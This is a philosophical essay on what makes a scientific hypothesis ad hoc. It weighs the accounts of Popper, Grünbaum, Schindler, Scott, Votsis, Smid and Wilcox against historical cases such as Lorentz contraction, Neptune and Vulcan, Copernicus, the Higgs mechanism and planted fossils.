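On the contraction hypothesis, the difference between the light's round-trip times along the two arms is always zero if the arms are equal, but depends on the apparatus's speed through the supposed ether if they are unequal. If the arms are two light-seconds and one light-second long, the difference is 2.5 seconds at 0.6 times the speed of light and about 3.33 seconds at 0.8. Kennedy and Thorndike therefore kept their apparatus still in the laboratory and watched the interference bands for months, while the Earth's rotation and its orbit round the Sun changed that speed. The bands did not show the shift that the contraction hypothesis predicted.

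So the contraction hypothesis made a new prediction, which was false. Popper conceded that it was independently testable after all. He still held that it was less testable than Einstein's special theory of relativity, and suggested that it might illustrate "degrees of ad hocness". Bamford objects that there can be no such degrees if "ad hoc" means "not independently testable", because a hypothesis either has an independent test or has none. Bamford is right about that definition. Popper could instead say that a hypothesis is more ad hoc the fewer independent tests it has, but then he would have to say how few tests are too few.

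In *Lorentz Contraction Vs. Einstein Contraction*, Giovanelli traces Grünbaum's defence of Lorentz's contraction hypothesis to a distinction Hans Reichenbach drew in the 1920s. In Einstein's theory, observers moving relative to one another get different lengths for the same rod because they disagree about which events happen at the same time. Lorentz, by contrast, claimed that a moving rod is shorter than it would be under the older physics. This is a claim about how matter behaves, so experiments can count against it.

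However, Kennedy and Thorndike did not refute the theory Lorentz held by 1904, which also said that motion through the ether slows physical processes by the same factor, √(1 − v²/c²). The atoms in a moving lamp then vibrate more slowly, so the lamp emits fewer waves each second. The position of the bands depends on how many waves one half of the beam lags behind the other, which is the time difference multiplied by the number of waves emitted per second. At 0.6 times the speed of light, the time difference is 2.5 seconds and the lamp runs at 0.8 of its normal rate, so the product is 2. At 0.8 times the speed of light, the figures are 3.33 and 0.6, and the product is again 2. The lag in waves is the same at every speed, so the bands should not move.

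Slowed clocks are testable as well. In 1938 Herbert Ives and G. R. Stilwell measured the slowing in light from fast-moving hydrogen atoms. But once Lorentz's theory includes both the contraction and the slowing, it makes the same predictions as Einstein's about such experiments, and no one can measure how fast anything is moving through the ether. So Popper's rule cannot explain why physicists came to prefer Einstein's theory to Lorentz's completed one.

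The rule does not explain the physicists' original complaints either. Lorentz, Michelson and Einstein all made theirs long before 1932, and none of the complaints is about a lack of tests. Schindler cites the historian Gerald Holton, who found that nobody at the time had proposed using the hypothesis's further predictions to decide whether to accept it. More generally, Smid finds no evidence in the scientific literature that scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc because it lacks testable consequences.

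### Independent support

Grünbaum concluded in 1976 that an ad hoc hypothesis can have further consequences, but that when people judge it ad hoc, these consequences either have no evidence in their favour or have turned out false. Many philosophers have therefore required independent support, meaning evidence beyond what the hypothesis was meant to explain. This requirement is stronger than testability, since Hall's altered law of gravity was easy to test but failed when astronomers applied it to the Moon.

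The stronger requirement also deals better with some of Popper's favourite targets. Musgrave, a philosopher sympathetic to Popper, imagines a follower of Newton who accuses anyone claiming to have refuted Newton of making up results out of envy. Musgrave calls this excuse untestable, but as Bamford replies, it can be tested, since dishonest people leave other traces of their dishonesty. The excuse is faulty because the Newtonian has not produced any such traces.

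In an older case, Lodovico delle Colombe believed with Aristotle that the Moon is a perfect sphere. When Galileo saw mountains and craters on it through his telescope, Colombe proposed that a smooth, transparent crystal covered them. Galileo replied that he would then pile the crystal on top of the mountains and make them even higher. Bamford points out that the Moon landings would have refuted Colombe's hypothesis, which philosophers sometimes present as untestable. It was testable in principle, though not in practice at the time. Colombe therefore passes Popper's rule if it requires only a test that is possible in principle. If the rule requires a practical test, whether a hypothesis is acceptable depends on the technology of the day. A simpler objection is that Colombe had no evidence for the crystal.

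Requiring independent support before taking a hypothesis seriously is too strict, though. Galle had good reason to look for Neptune before anyone had recognized it as a planet. The requirement is more plausible for believing a hypothesis, but philosophers have argued that even a hypothesis with independent support can be ad hoc.

One of their examples comes from Philip Gosse, an English naturalist who proposed in 1857 that God had created the earth with fossils already in the rocks. He reasoned that anything created full-grown must bear the marks of a past it never had, as a newly created tree would have rings. This let him accept both the geologists' observations and a recent creation. Worrall had used Gosse's proposal to illustrate a hypothesis without independent support. Schindler repeats an objection by another philosopher, Eric Barnes. If the proposal covers all fossils, not just those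 already in museums, it predicts that people will go on finding them. People find new fossils every year, and each one seems to be independent support for the proposal, even though it is surely still ad hoc.

Defenders of independent support could reply that another fossil is only more evidence of the same kind, and that support has to come from a different kind of fact. Schindler has some sympathy with this reply, but he still thinks independent support is not enough to stop a hypothesis from being ad hoc.

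The reply is right about fossils, but it needs strengthening. Geologists now date rocks by measuring how much of their uranium has decayed into lead, and many rocks turn out to be more than a billion years old. These measurements are a very different kind of fact from fossils, and Gosse knew nothing about them. But if his idea is that God made the earth look old in every way, it predicts them too. Neither new fossils nor old-looking rocks give us a reason to prefer Gosse's proposal, because ordinary geology predicts both at least as well. Lakatos's definition already excludes such cases, since it requires a novel fact to be one that the rival theory makes improbable or rules out.

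Schindler's more realistic example is the Higgs mechanism, by which particle physicists explain why some fundamental particles have mass. Physicists had several complaints about it. The theory doesn't fix the masses of the particles, so they have to put in the measured values by hand. The mechanism also requires a cancellation precise to about 34 orders of magnitude, which they can't explain. In 2012 experimenters at CERN found the particle that the mechanism predicted. Simon Friederich and colleagues argued that this independent support meant the mechanism was no longer ad hoc. Schindler disagrees, because the discovery resolved none of the original complaints.

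This case seems less damaging to independent support than he suggests. Physicists could dislike the Higgs mechanism because they doubted it was real or because it left too much unexplained. The discovery removed most of the doubt but did not answer the second complaint. If "ad hoc" means adopted without adequate reason, then accepting the mechanism now is not ad hoc, even for physicists who hope to replace it with something less arbitrary.

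### The tacking problem

A more technical difficulty affects both testability and support. Suppose Anna blames her rash on a neighbour's curse, which has no other observable effects. She then adds a prediction that a particular horse, at odds of 50 to 1, will win on Saturday. Her new hypothesis, "my neighbour cursed me and this horse will win", is independently testable. If the horse wins, Anna has made a surprising and correct prediction. Philosophers call this the tacking problem, because anyone can make any theory more testable by tacking an unrelated claim on to it.

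Popper noticed the trick himself and required that the hypothesis also pass some of its new tests. This is not enough, since people can tack on claims that turn out to be true.

Putting numbers on Anna's beliefs shows what has gone wrong. Suppose she gives the curse a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the horse winning 1 in 50, and that the two are unrelated. The probability that both claims are true is 1 in 50,000. After the horse wins, it is 1 in 1,000. The combined hypothesis is now fifty times more probable, but only because the claim about the horse turned out to be true. The probability of the curse is still 1 in 1,000.

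A correct prediction therefore helps a revision only if it raises the probability of the part that does the explaining. To address this, Lakatos borrowed a condition from the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, that the added claims must be connected with the rest "more intimately than by mere conjunction". Lakatos's objection to revisions unrelated to a programme's guiding ideas serves the same purpose. But he admitted that this condition is a kind of appeal to simplicity. Although he had criticized Duhem for leaving simplicity to taste and fashion, he did not say precisely what makes a connection intimate enough.

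### More content, or more truth?

In 1976 Grünbaum also challenged the idea of increased content, on which Popper's rule depends. Worrall reports that Popper gave six definitions of a theory's content and that Grünbaum showed five of them to be useless for this purpose. The natural definition, that a new system has more content than an old one if it implies everything the old one did and more, fails because a revised system contradicts the one it replaces. Before 1846, astronomers' assumptions implied that no unknown planet was noticeably disturbing Uranus, and Le Verrier's implied that one was. Each system had a consequence that the other denied, so neither could imply everything the other did. Counting consequences doesn't help, because every theory has infinitely many.

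Popper's remaining definition set a theory's content equal to 1 minus its probability. But he also believed that every universal theory has a probability of zero. All such theories would then have a content of 1, so no revision of Newton's theory could increase its content.

Worrall accepts these criticisms and thinks that Popper was measuring the wrong thing. The number of correct predictions increased in 1846, but the total number of predictions did not. On his account, a good revision leads to at least one correct prediction that differs both from what the old system predicted and from the data people used to construct the revision. (Why data used in this way should count for less is a separate question.) Vulcan fails because the predictions were wrong. Velikovsky's theory fails because he used the absence of records to pick out the peoples who he said had repressed the memory of his catastrophes,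 so that absence can't also count as the correct prediction Worrall requires.

Worrall would also ask how much support a revision brings, rather than whether it is legitimate. His example is the epicycle. Mars normally drifts eastward against the stars, but sometimes it stops, moves backwards for a while and then carries on. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, explained this by having Mars move on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves round a larger one. The epicycle also correctly implies that Mars is closest to us, and so should look brightest, in the middle of its backward motion. This gives Ptolemy's theory some support, even though people often cite the epicycle as a typical ad hoc hypothesis. Copernicus's theory gets more support, because if the Earth and Mars both go round the Sun, the Earth regularly overtakes Mars, and both the backward motion and the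 brightness follow without any special adjustment.

Bamford doubts that scientists should aim for more content. In one of his examples, we believe that all red-winged parrots have black backs, then discover that the females have green ones. The revised belief, "Males have black backs and females have green backs," is better because it is closer to the truth, even though it tells us no more about the world than the old one did. He also argues that science can progress by claiming less. Engineers found that Hooke's law fails for springs stretched too far, and that machine parts such as railway axles can break after long use under loads that were safe when the parts were new. With each discovery, they applied the law to fewer cases.

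Worrall's version can account for Hooke's law, because the engineers who restricted the law were also learning when metal breaks, and so could make more correct predictions overall. It accounts less easily for another of Bamford's points, that scientists sometimes remove an anomaly just by correcting a mistake. Some of the error in the tables for Uranus came from faults in the tables themselves. Correcting these faults predicted no new fact about the heavens, but nobody would call the correction ad hoc, because other astronomers could check the calculations and find the same faults. Similarly, if Anna knew before the rash that prawns often give her one and that she had eaten some on Tuesday, she has good reason to blame the prawns without eating any more.

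## Must a good revision fit what is already believed?

If Anna knows that prawns often give her a rash, her reason for blaming them for a new rash comes from something she already believed. Schindler bases his account of ad hoc hypotheses on reasons of this kind. Suppose scientists introduce a hypothesis H to save a theory T from evidence E. Schindler calls H ad hoc if E is evidence for H but neither T nor the accepted background theories give a good reason to believe H rather than its denial. When T or the background theories do give such a reason, he says that H "coheres" with them. If H sets a quantity to a particular value, the reason must favor that value over others.

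Coherence requires T to be consistent with H and to give a reason to believe it, for example by implying H, explaining why H should be true, or ruling out the alternatives. The theory that supplies the reason must also have evidence in its favour. Otherwise Anna could invent a theory of curses to justify blaming her neighbour. Schindler also requires the reasons to be theoretical, so new observations in favour of H do not by themselves stop H from being ad hoc.

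### The planets that stay near the Sun

Venus never appears more than about 47 degrees from the Sun, and Mercury never more than about 28. In Ptolemy's system each planet moves on an epicycle whose centre goes round the Earth, and nothing fixes how long the centre takes to go round. If the centre of Venus's epicycle took 300 days, it would gain about 0.21 degrees a day on the Sun. After some 840 days it would be opposite the Sun, and people would see Venus at midnight. Ptolemaic astronomers ruled this out by requiring the centres of both epicycles to stay on the line between the Earth and the Sun. This requirement gives the right result, but Schindler calls it ad hoc because they had no reason to believe it apart from the observations it was meant to fit.

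Copernicus put the orbits of Mercury and Venus inside the Earth's orbit round the Sun. A planet on a smaller orbit than ours can never appear opposite the Sun, so he needed no extra rule. We see the planet farthest from the Sun when our line of sight just touches its orbit. That line is then at right angles to the line from the planet to the Sun, so for circular orbits

sin(greatest angle from the Sun) = planet's distance from the Sun / Earth's distance from the Sun

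For 47 degrees this gives Venus a distance of 0.73 times the Earth's, close to the modern figure of 0.72. For 28 degrees it gives Mercury 0.47, about right for the far end of its rather elongated orbit.

Copernicus also relied on observation to decide which planets belong inside the Earth's orbit. But he got more from his assumption than Ptolemy got from the rule. Ptolemy could work out the size of Venus's epicycle only relative to the distance of its centre, which his theory left open. Copernicus's arrangement also explains why the Sun and Moon, unlike the planets, never seem to move backwards. The Sun is at the centre and the Moon goes round us, so the Earth never overtakes either.

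Copernicus compared Ptolemaic astronomers to an artist who copies the hands, feet and head from different models and ends up with "a monster rather than a man". He used many epicycles himself and was not objecting to them as such.

### Copernicus's distant stars

Copernicus's theory faced an anomaly. If the Earth goes round the Sun, we see the stars from different places during the year, so they should appear to shift slightly. Astronomers call this shift parallax, and nobody managed to observe it until the nineteenth century. Copernicus answered that the stars are much farther away than people thought.

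The stars had to be very far away. A star's parallax in arcminutes is about 3,438 divided by its distance, measured in units of the Earth's distance from the Sun. If an astronomer who can measure to one arcminute sees no shift, every star must be more than about 3,400 units away. Saturn, the outermost planet then known, is less than 10 units from the Sun. Copernicus therefore had to assume an enormous empty space between Saturn and the stars. He was right, since even the nearest star is about 270,000 units away.

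Schindler counts the claim as ad hoc because it did not cohere with the accepted theories of the time. He adds that ad hocness comes in degrees, and that Copernicus needed fewer such assumptions than Ptolemy to explain the motions of the planets.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with what Schindler writes about Neptune. He holds that the Neptune hypothesis was never ad hoc, because Newton's theory gave good reason to believe in another planet, given the irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. But Newton's theory gives this reason only when combined with the irregularities. In the same way, Copernicus's theory and the lack of visible parallax together imply that the stars are very distant. If a theory and an observation can jointly supply the reason for a hypothesis, neither hypothesis is ad hoc; otherwise, both seem to be.

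Part of the trouble is that Schindler words his definition in two ways. He first calls a hypothesis ad hoc if it fails to cohere with T or fails to cohere with the background theories, and then, more precisely, if it coheres with neither. The hypothesis that the stars are very distant fitted Copernicus's theory but not the background theories, so it is ad hoc on the first wording and arguably not on the second. A better explanation of the difference is that a reason carries more weight when it comes from a well-supported theory, and Newton's theory had more than 150 years of success behind it in 1846, while Copernicus's was new.

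### The dispute over the Higgs mechanism

The standard model of particle physics was also very successful, yet physicists complained for decades that one part of it, the Higgs mechanism, was ad hoc. Without a certain symmetry, the model's equations stop giving sensible predictions at very high energies, and writing in the particles' masses directly would destroy that symmetry. The Higgs mechanism instead adds a new field, and particles that interact more strongly with this field have greater mass.

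Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2014), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, collect complaints about the mechanism. Steven Weinberg, who built it into the theory in 1967, admitted that his model had "too many arbitrary features" for people to take some of its predictions very seriously. The new field's particle would have no spin, and the only spinless particles physicists had found were made of smaller ones. Physicists could derive a similar mechanism in superconductors from the behaviour of pairs of electrons, but in the standard model they chose the field's properties to give the right result. Gian Francesco Giudice of CERN called the structure "frightfully ad hoc", and counted 13 adjustable numbers that physicists have to take from experiments.

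Many physicists thought the most serious complaint was about the unexplained cancellation behind the mass of the Higgs particle. This mass is the sum of a "bare" mass, which the theory does not fix, and a contribution from the particle's interactions. For a spinless particle like the Higgs, that contribution grows with the square of the highest energy at which the theory holds. If the standard model holds up to 10¹⁹ GeV (a unit that physicists use for both energy and mass), the two parts must cancel to about one part in (10¹⁹/125)², or roughly 10³⁴, to leave the observed 125 GeV.

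Friederich and colleagues judge the mechanism by an older account, which Jarrett Leplin published in 1975. On Leplin's account, a hypothesis H is ad hoc only if it meets five conditions:

1. E is an anomaly for T, but not for T together with H.
2. E is the only evidence for H, and H has no other use in the theory's domain and no independent theoretical support.
3. There is not enough reason to hold that H is true, or that it is false.
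4. H is consistent with accepted theory and with the essential claims of T.
5. T has other problems that seem connected with E, and solving any of them properly would take a more fundamental theory.

Strictly, the Higgs mechanism fails the first condition, because Leplin assumes that scientists already held T when E turned up. Nobody ever proposed the standard model without the mechanism as a theory of our world, because all its particles would have been massless and physicists had long known that electrons have mass. Friederich and colleagues think this condition should be looser, and argue that the mechanism met the others until 2012. When experimenters found the Higgs boson that year, the masses were no longer the only evidence for the mechanism, so it stopped being ad hoc. Friederich and colleagues accept that the discovery solved none of the other problems, and even think it made them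 more pressing.

Schindler still calls the mechanism ad hoc, because it is as arbitrary as before. He also doubts that the discovery changed physicists' minds about this. Friederich and colleagues cite Christof Wetterich, who argues that the precise cancellation is only a product of the calculation method. Schindler points out that Wetterich was referring to his own result, published in 1984.

On Schindler's account, a hypothesis we know to be true can still count as ad hoc, because observations can't supply the theoretical reasons he asks for. He accepts this, and sensibly recommends keeping the mechanism unless someone finds an equally accurate theory that is less arbitrary. But calling a hypothesis ad hoc then means only that nothing else people accept explains why it should be true, and they may still have adequate reason to accept it.

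Schindler's own survey suggests that most scientists don't use "ad hoc" to mean that a hypothesis coheres poorly with what we know. Only about 40 per cent of the natural and social scientists surveyed, and about the same share of the philosophers, agreed that ad hoc hypotheses have this feature, the lowest figure for any of the four features in the survey. About 60 per cent of the scientists and 67.5 per cent of the philosophers agreed that ad hoc hypotheses lack independent support. However, more than half of each group also agreed that ad hoc hypotheses have many free parameters (quantities that scientists set by fitting the data). Schindler can explain this answer, because the theory gives no reason for a free parameter's value.

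### Planck's quanta

Schindler's best example of an ad hoc step that turned out to be right is Max Planck's explanation of the radiation from hot bodies. In the physics of the time, a vibrating part of a hot body could have any amount of energy. On average it should have the same amount, u, which depends only on the temperature, however fast it vibrates. Hot bodies should therefore give off huge amounts of radiation at high frequencies, and they do not. Planck assumed that a part vibrating with frequency ν can have energy only in whole multiples of hν, where h is a constant. The average energy is then

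hν / (e^(hν/u) − 1)

When hν is a tenth of u, the average is 0.95u, so the restriction makes little difference. When hν is ten times u, the average is about 0.00045u, because there is rarely enough heat energy for even one unit. The formula therefore agrees with the old physics at low frequencies and removes the excess at high ones.

Accepted physics gave no reason to think that energy comes in units, and Planck himself was not very happy with the idea. Schindler reports that physicists worked for decades on a theory that would provide a reason. He concludes that we have to set aside the rule against ad hoc hypotheses when nothing else fits the facts.

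Scott (2011), in *Moving Too Fast*, denies that Planck's step was ad hoc. An earlier formula, Wien's law, was accurate for part of the spectrum, and to agree with it Planck had to make the unit of energy exactly proportional to the frequency. This explains the size of the units, but not why energy should come in units. In 1900 the only reason to believe that it did was the radiation itself.

### Does the test favour established belief?

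The main objection to Schindler's test is that requiring a revision to fit accepted theory puts anyone defending a radical theory at a disadvantage, even when the theory is true. Copernicus's hypothesis that the stars are extremely distant and Planck's hypothesis of energy quanta were both right, but both did badly on the test because they conflicted with what scientists already believed.

The test can also be too lenient toward established errors. Colombe proposed that an invisible crystal made the Moon a perfect sphere despite its mountains, and this fitted the accepted physics of his day very well. Aristotle's followers believed that all heavenly bodies are perfect spheres. Given that belief and what Galileo saw through his telescope, something transparent had to be filling the valleys. Schindler could reply that there was little evidence for this belief, so it gave Colombe no good reason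 to propose the crystal. That reply is fair, but it means a revision should fit what people have evidence for, whether or not they already believe it.

People easily mistake familiarity with an assumption for evidence that it is true. Agassi (1975), in *Towards a theory of ad hoc hypotheses*, remarks that Ptolemy's epicycles had "gained the legitimacy of regular customers", whereas those of Copernicus were stop-gaps. Ptolemy's epicycles had gained this legitimacy because astronomers were used to them, not because they were better supported.

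The objection is weaker if we separate accepting a hypothesis from working on it. In the early twentieth century Alfred Wegener argued that the continents drifted apart by ploughing through the ocean floor. Critics showed that the forces he relied on were far too weak. Alexander du Toit suggested that radioactive heat melts the ocean floor at the edges of the continents. Scott calls this ad hoc, because hardly anyone knew anything about the geology of the ocean floor and there were other ways to reconcile the theory with the evidence. Geologists later accepted that the continents move, after learning more about the ocean floor and what could move continents. On Scott's view, du Toit was free to test his suggestion, or even use it as a placeholder, but should not yet have made it part of his theory. A geologist could follow this advice without giving up on continental drift. Similarly, Copernicus's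 readers could reasonably have doubted that the stars were so far away and still tried to measure their parallax.

### Entailment, monsters and magic

Scott's own test is whether the revision was the only one available. Scott starts with the core theory and its auxiliaries, removes the auxiliaries that, together with the core, conflict with E, and then removes any that conflict with the new hypothesis. The new hypothesis is not ad hoc if the core, the remaining auxiliaries and E together imply it, or imply that it is highly probable.

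Scott applies the test to Franciscus Linus, who believed in the seventeenth century that a vacuum cannot exist in nature. When experimenters stood a tube of mercury upside down in a dish of mercury, a space appeared at the top of the tube. Linus said that an invisible material, the funiculus, filled the space and held up the mercury. But he could equally have said that mercury gives off a vapour or that gases pass through glass, so his choice was arbitrary.

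Anna's case does well on this test. If the medicine is safe, something else caused her rash, but not necessarily prawns. If the medicine is safe and she knows that she ate prawns and that they give her a rash half the time, the probability that they were enough to cause this one is 0.50/0.51, or about 98 per cent. The 0.51 is her total chance of a rash that week, including the 2 per cent chance from other causes.

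The test works less well on Scott's astronomical examples. She holds that Newton's theory and the evidence implied the existence of Vulcan, and that accepting it was therefore not ad hoc. But Le Verrier first preferred a ring of small bodies. At most, the theory and the evidence implied some unseen matter near the Sun, so accepting a single planet should count as ad hoc by her test.

Using the test also means taking the core theory for granted, as Scott accepts. Her example is people who believe that the Bible dates the first human correctly. When scientists found older human-like fossils, these believers decided that the fossils came from creatures without souls. Given everything else they believed, no other conclusion was open to them, so Scott does not count it as ad hoc, although she thinks the theory should be abandoned. Her test therefore can't be used to decide whether a theory is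 worth saving.

Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, gives up on defining "ad hoc" and measures something more specific, which he calls monstrousness, after Frankenstein's monster. A hypothesis is monstrous to the extent that evidence for one part of it is no evidence for the others. Two parts are "disjointed" if they have no content in common, if the truth of either leaves the probability of the other unchanged, and if they do not together imply some basic fact that neither implies alone. All of this must also hold for their consequences. Votsis then considers every way of dividing the hypothesis in two:

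monstrousness = number of disjointed pairs of parts / total number of pairs

Anna's combination of a curse and a winning horse would score high. Newton's theory combined with the existence of Neptune would score much lower, because together they imply deviations in Uranus's orbit that neither implies alone.

Many bad rescues pass the same test. Velikovsky's claim about comets and his claim that humanity represses the memory of catastrophes together imply that people repressed the memory of the comets, though neither claim implies this alone. A rescue has to connect with the theory in some such way to work. The measure is therefore better at detecting irrelevant additions than convenient ones. Votsis does not claim that every ad hoc hypothesis is monstrous, and he admits that nobody can calculate the measure in practice, because doing so requires the objective probabilities of all the parts.

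Smid compares an ad hoc solution to magic because it removes a problem without giving any insight into it. Either the solution does not explain how the problem arose, or it has no good explanation itself, when people can reasonably demand both. This is why "except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit" is worse than an exception for bread that contains a poison.

Unlike Schindler's definition, Smid's also applies where no prediction has failed. In early set theory, any condition was supposed to define a set. Bertrand Russell asked about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. We could reply that every condition defines a set except the ones that lead to contradictions. This removes all such paradoxes at once, but does not explain why those sets do not exist. George Boolos favoured the view that sets form in stages, each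 set from things that exist at an earlier stage. This explains why Russell's set does not exist, since there is no stage at which it could form.

Smid has no theory of when a demand for explanation is reasonable. According to Smid, the philosopher Penelope Maddy thinks the axioms of set theory need no such explanation, because it is enough that they are simple, powerful and apparently free of contradiction. If she is right, they were never ad hoc. Smid's definition clarifies what the two sides disagree about but does not settle the dispute.

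### Is it only a matter of taste?

The historian Gerald Holton thought that such disagreements had a simpler source in scientists' taste and feeling. According to Holton, whom Votsis quotes, physicists called ad hoc hypotheses "natural", "plausible" or "elegant" when they accepted them, and "artificial", "contrived" or "ugly" when they rejected them. Holton also found that scientists disagreed about which hypotheses were ad hoc, and sometimes changed their own minds. He concluded that philosophers need to understand scientists' taste and feeling as well as logic.

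Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, goes further and argues that the term "ad hoc" is meaningless and useless, because scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense and can withdraw it when new data come in. Schindler quotes his conclusion that there are "only hypotheses—full stop".

The argument from new data is weak. If a hypothesis is ad hoc because people lack adequate reason to accept it, we should expect the label to stop applying when they find one. The word "untested" is meaningful even though it also stops applying to a hypothesis once someone tests it.

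Disagreement is a better argument, but scientists who disagree about whether a hypothesis is ad hoc may simply be mistaken, as Schindler points out. Friederich and colleagues add that the physicists who criticized the Higgs mechanism appealed to principles they also used elsewhere, such as the principle that a theory should not depend on an extremely precise cancellation. These principles may be wrong, and some physicists began to doubt them after 2012, but people can use evidence to argue about them, which they can't do with taste.

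Schindler thinks his survey also counts against Hunt. Only about a fifth of the natural scientists and philosophers, and an eighth of the social scientists, said that ad hoc hypotheses are nothing to worry about. Many of those who would allow them in some circumstances named conditions, such as the hypothesis being testable or there being no alternative. These answers show that scientists don't regard calling a hypothesis ad hoc as a mere expression of taste. But the questions were about ad hoc hypotheses in general, so the answers don't show that two scientists would agree about a particular one.

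One of Hunt's own case studies suggests that strong evidence can outweigh taste. His dissertation, *We Shall Have to Make the Best of It* (2005), is about the cosmologist Dennis Sciama, who supported the steady-state theory, according to which the universe has always existed and always looks the same on the largest scales. Sciama liked the theory partly for aesthetic reasons and spent several years trying to save it from data that conflicted with it. He gave it up in 1966 because the evidence about the distribution of quasars, which are very bright and distant objects, had become too reliable to explain away.

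Holton's list of words for rejected hypotheses also includes "improbable" and "unlikely". A physicist who uses either word is making a claim that could be mistaken, whereas "ugly" may only express a feeling.

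## What does an added hypothesis cost in probability?

Calling a new hypothesis improbable does not by itself show that anything is wrong with the theory it protects, but two rules of probability connect these claims.

The first is about believing two things at once. The probability that T and A* are both true is

P(T and A*) = P(T) × P(A*|T)

P(A*|T) is the probability of the replacement auxiliary if the core theory is true. Suppose Anna is 95 per cent confident that her medicine is safe and thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that Tuesday's dinner contained prawns. The probability that the medicine is safe and that she ate prawns is 0.95 × 0.02, or 1.9 per cent. T and A* together are less probable than T alone, unless A* is certain given T or T has a probability of zero.

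Wilcox calls this the "likelihood-prior trade-off". E is more probable given T and A* than given T alone, but T and A* together have a lower prior probability than T alone. In his experience, people often forget the lower prior and assume that adding an auxiliary doesn't reduce it so long as the auxiliary is possibly true.

This rule alone gives no reason to doubt T. Adding any uncertain claim to T, including the original auxiliary, gives a combination less probable than T alone, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Thinking of A* doesn't make T itself less probable. E lowers the probability of T only if E is less probable on T than on the denial of T, so we need to know P(E|T).

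### Averaging over the auxiliaries

To find P(E|T), list the possible auxiliaries so that exactly one of them is true. Then

P(E|T) = P(E|T and A₁) × P(A₁|T) + P(E|T and A₂) × P(A₂|T) + …

P(E|T) is therefore an average of E's probability under each auxiliary, weighted by how probable that auxiliary is given T. Paul Draper applies the same rule to proposed explanations of why God permits evil.

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that Anna ate prawns. If the medicine is safe, her chance of a rash is 50 per cent if she ate them and 1 per cent if she did not. Her overall chance of a rash with a safe medicine is therefore 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 2 per cent. This figure already includes the possibility that she ate prawns, so merely thinking of that possibility does not raise it. A receipt for prawns would raise it, because the chance that she ate them would go from 2 per cent to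 nearly 100.

Real people never list every auxiliary hypothesis. If Anna had forgotten that food can cause rashes, thinking of prawns might show her that her estimate of 2 per cent for P(E|T) was too low. But she would then be correcting a mistake, and she should correct it by the same amount whether or not she wants to keep taking the medicine.

When Wilcox states the averaging rule, he weights each auxiliary by its plain probability, P(A), instead of P(A|T). This gives the right answer only if T doesn't change the probability of each auxiliary. He uses the correct weights in his main test.

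The rule applies to rival theories as well. Wilcox's example is a forest where most of the butterflies have camouflaged wings. Natural selection explains this only with the auxiliary hypothesis that camouflage protects butterflies from predators. This hypothesis is so probable that adding it lowers the overall probability very little.

### Fossils planted to test our faith

The comedian Bill Hicks described meeting a man who believed that the world was 12,000 years old. When Hicks asked about dinosaur fossils, the man said that God had put them there to test our faith, a different motive from the one Gosse suggested. Wilcox uses the story to illustrate his own test. T with A* accommodates E at least as well as a rival theory R if

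P(E|R) ≤ P(E|T and A*) × P(A*|T)

The test follows from Bayes' rule. Before the evidence, the odds of T against R are P(T)/P(R). After it, the odds of T and A* together against R are

[P(T) / P(R)] × [P(E|T and A*) × P(A*|T)] / P(E|R)

If the second factor is at least 1, then T and A* together do at least as well against R after the evidence as T alone did before it. Wilcox calls A* ad hoc if someone picks it to save T and it fails this test when R is the denial of T. The larger the shortfall, the more ad hoc A* is.

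In the fossil case, T is that the earth is 12,000 years old, and R is that it is 4.5 billion years old and that ordinary geology is correct. Wilcox assumes for simplicity that one of the two is true. He gives the fossils a probability of 0.5 on R and 1 on T with A*, because A* is that God planted them. But he puts the probability that God would do this, given a young earth, at 0.01. The product, 1 × 0.01 = 0.01, is a fiftieth of the 0.5 on R, so the man's explanation is ad hoc.

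We can continue the example to see what happens to T. Suppose that T and R were equally probable before anyone found a fossil, and that fossils have a negligible chance of existing on a young earth unless God planted them. P(E|T) is then about 0.01, and

P(T|E) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.02

The belief in a young earth falls from 50 per cent to about 2. If P(A*|T) had been 0.5, the fossils would have been equally probable on both theories and T would have stayed at 50 per cent. Other values give these results:

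| P(A*\|T) | P(T\|E), starting from 50% | P(T\|E), starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% |

An improbable auxiliary can still be acceptable, because the test depends on how well the rival predicts the evidence. Wilcox compares his account with one by Robin Collins, who argues for God's existence from the fact that the physical constants seem finely tuned to permit life. An atheist could add to atheism the claim that our universe permits life, which makes the tuning unsurprising. Collins replies that a hypothesis suffers from "probabilistic tension" when one part of it is very unlikely given another, and that this is a reason to reject it. Wilcox agrees that such tension counts against a hypothesis, but points out that A* can still pass if E is even less probable on the rival. If fossils had a probability of only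 0.001 on ordinary geology, the planted-fossils story would pass easily, and the probability of a young earth would rise from 50 to 91 per cent.

Sometimes there is already evidence about the auxiliary, as there was against the heavier Venus that Le Verrier considered to explain Mercury's motion. James Hawthorne analyses such cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* (2025). Suppose that a heavier Venus made Mercury's motion 50 times more probable, but that the other observations favoured the accepted mass by 1,000 to 1. Newton's theory with the heavier Venus would then be 50/1,000, or a twentieth, as probable as Newton's theory with the accepted mass. If E contradicts T with A, replacing A with any auxiliary that makes T consistent with E raises the probability above zero, but T can still end up far less probable than its rival.

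### When each fact needs its own auxiliary

A theory's probability falls further when it needs a new auxiliary hypothesis for each new fact. Wilcox illustrates this with four facts from Darwin's case against special creation, the view that God made each species separately. Blind insects in American caves resemble the sighted insects outside those caves more than they resemble the blind insects in European caves. Some geese that live on dry land have webbed feet. Organs tend to resemble earlier, transitional ones, without sudden leaps in structure. A human hand, a horse's leg, a porpoise's paddle and a bat's wing contain the same bones in the same relative positions.

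A believer in special creation can explain each fact about living things by saying that it pleased God to make them that way. Darwin complained that this was "only restating the fact in dignified language". Wilcox finds this complaint inadequate, because saying that God wanted some land birds to have webbed feet is different from saying that they have them. He objects instead that each claim about God's wishes was uncertain before people knew the fact it was meant to explain.

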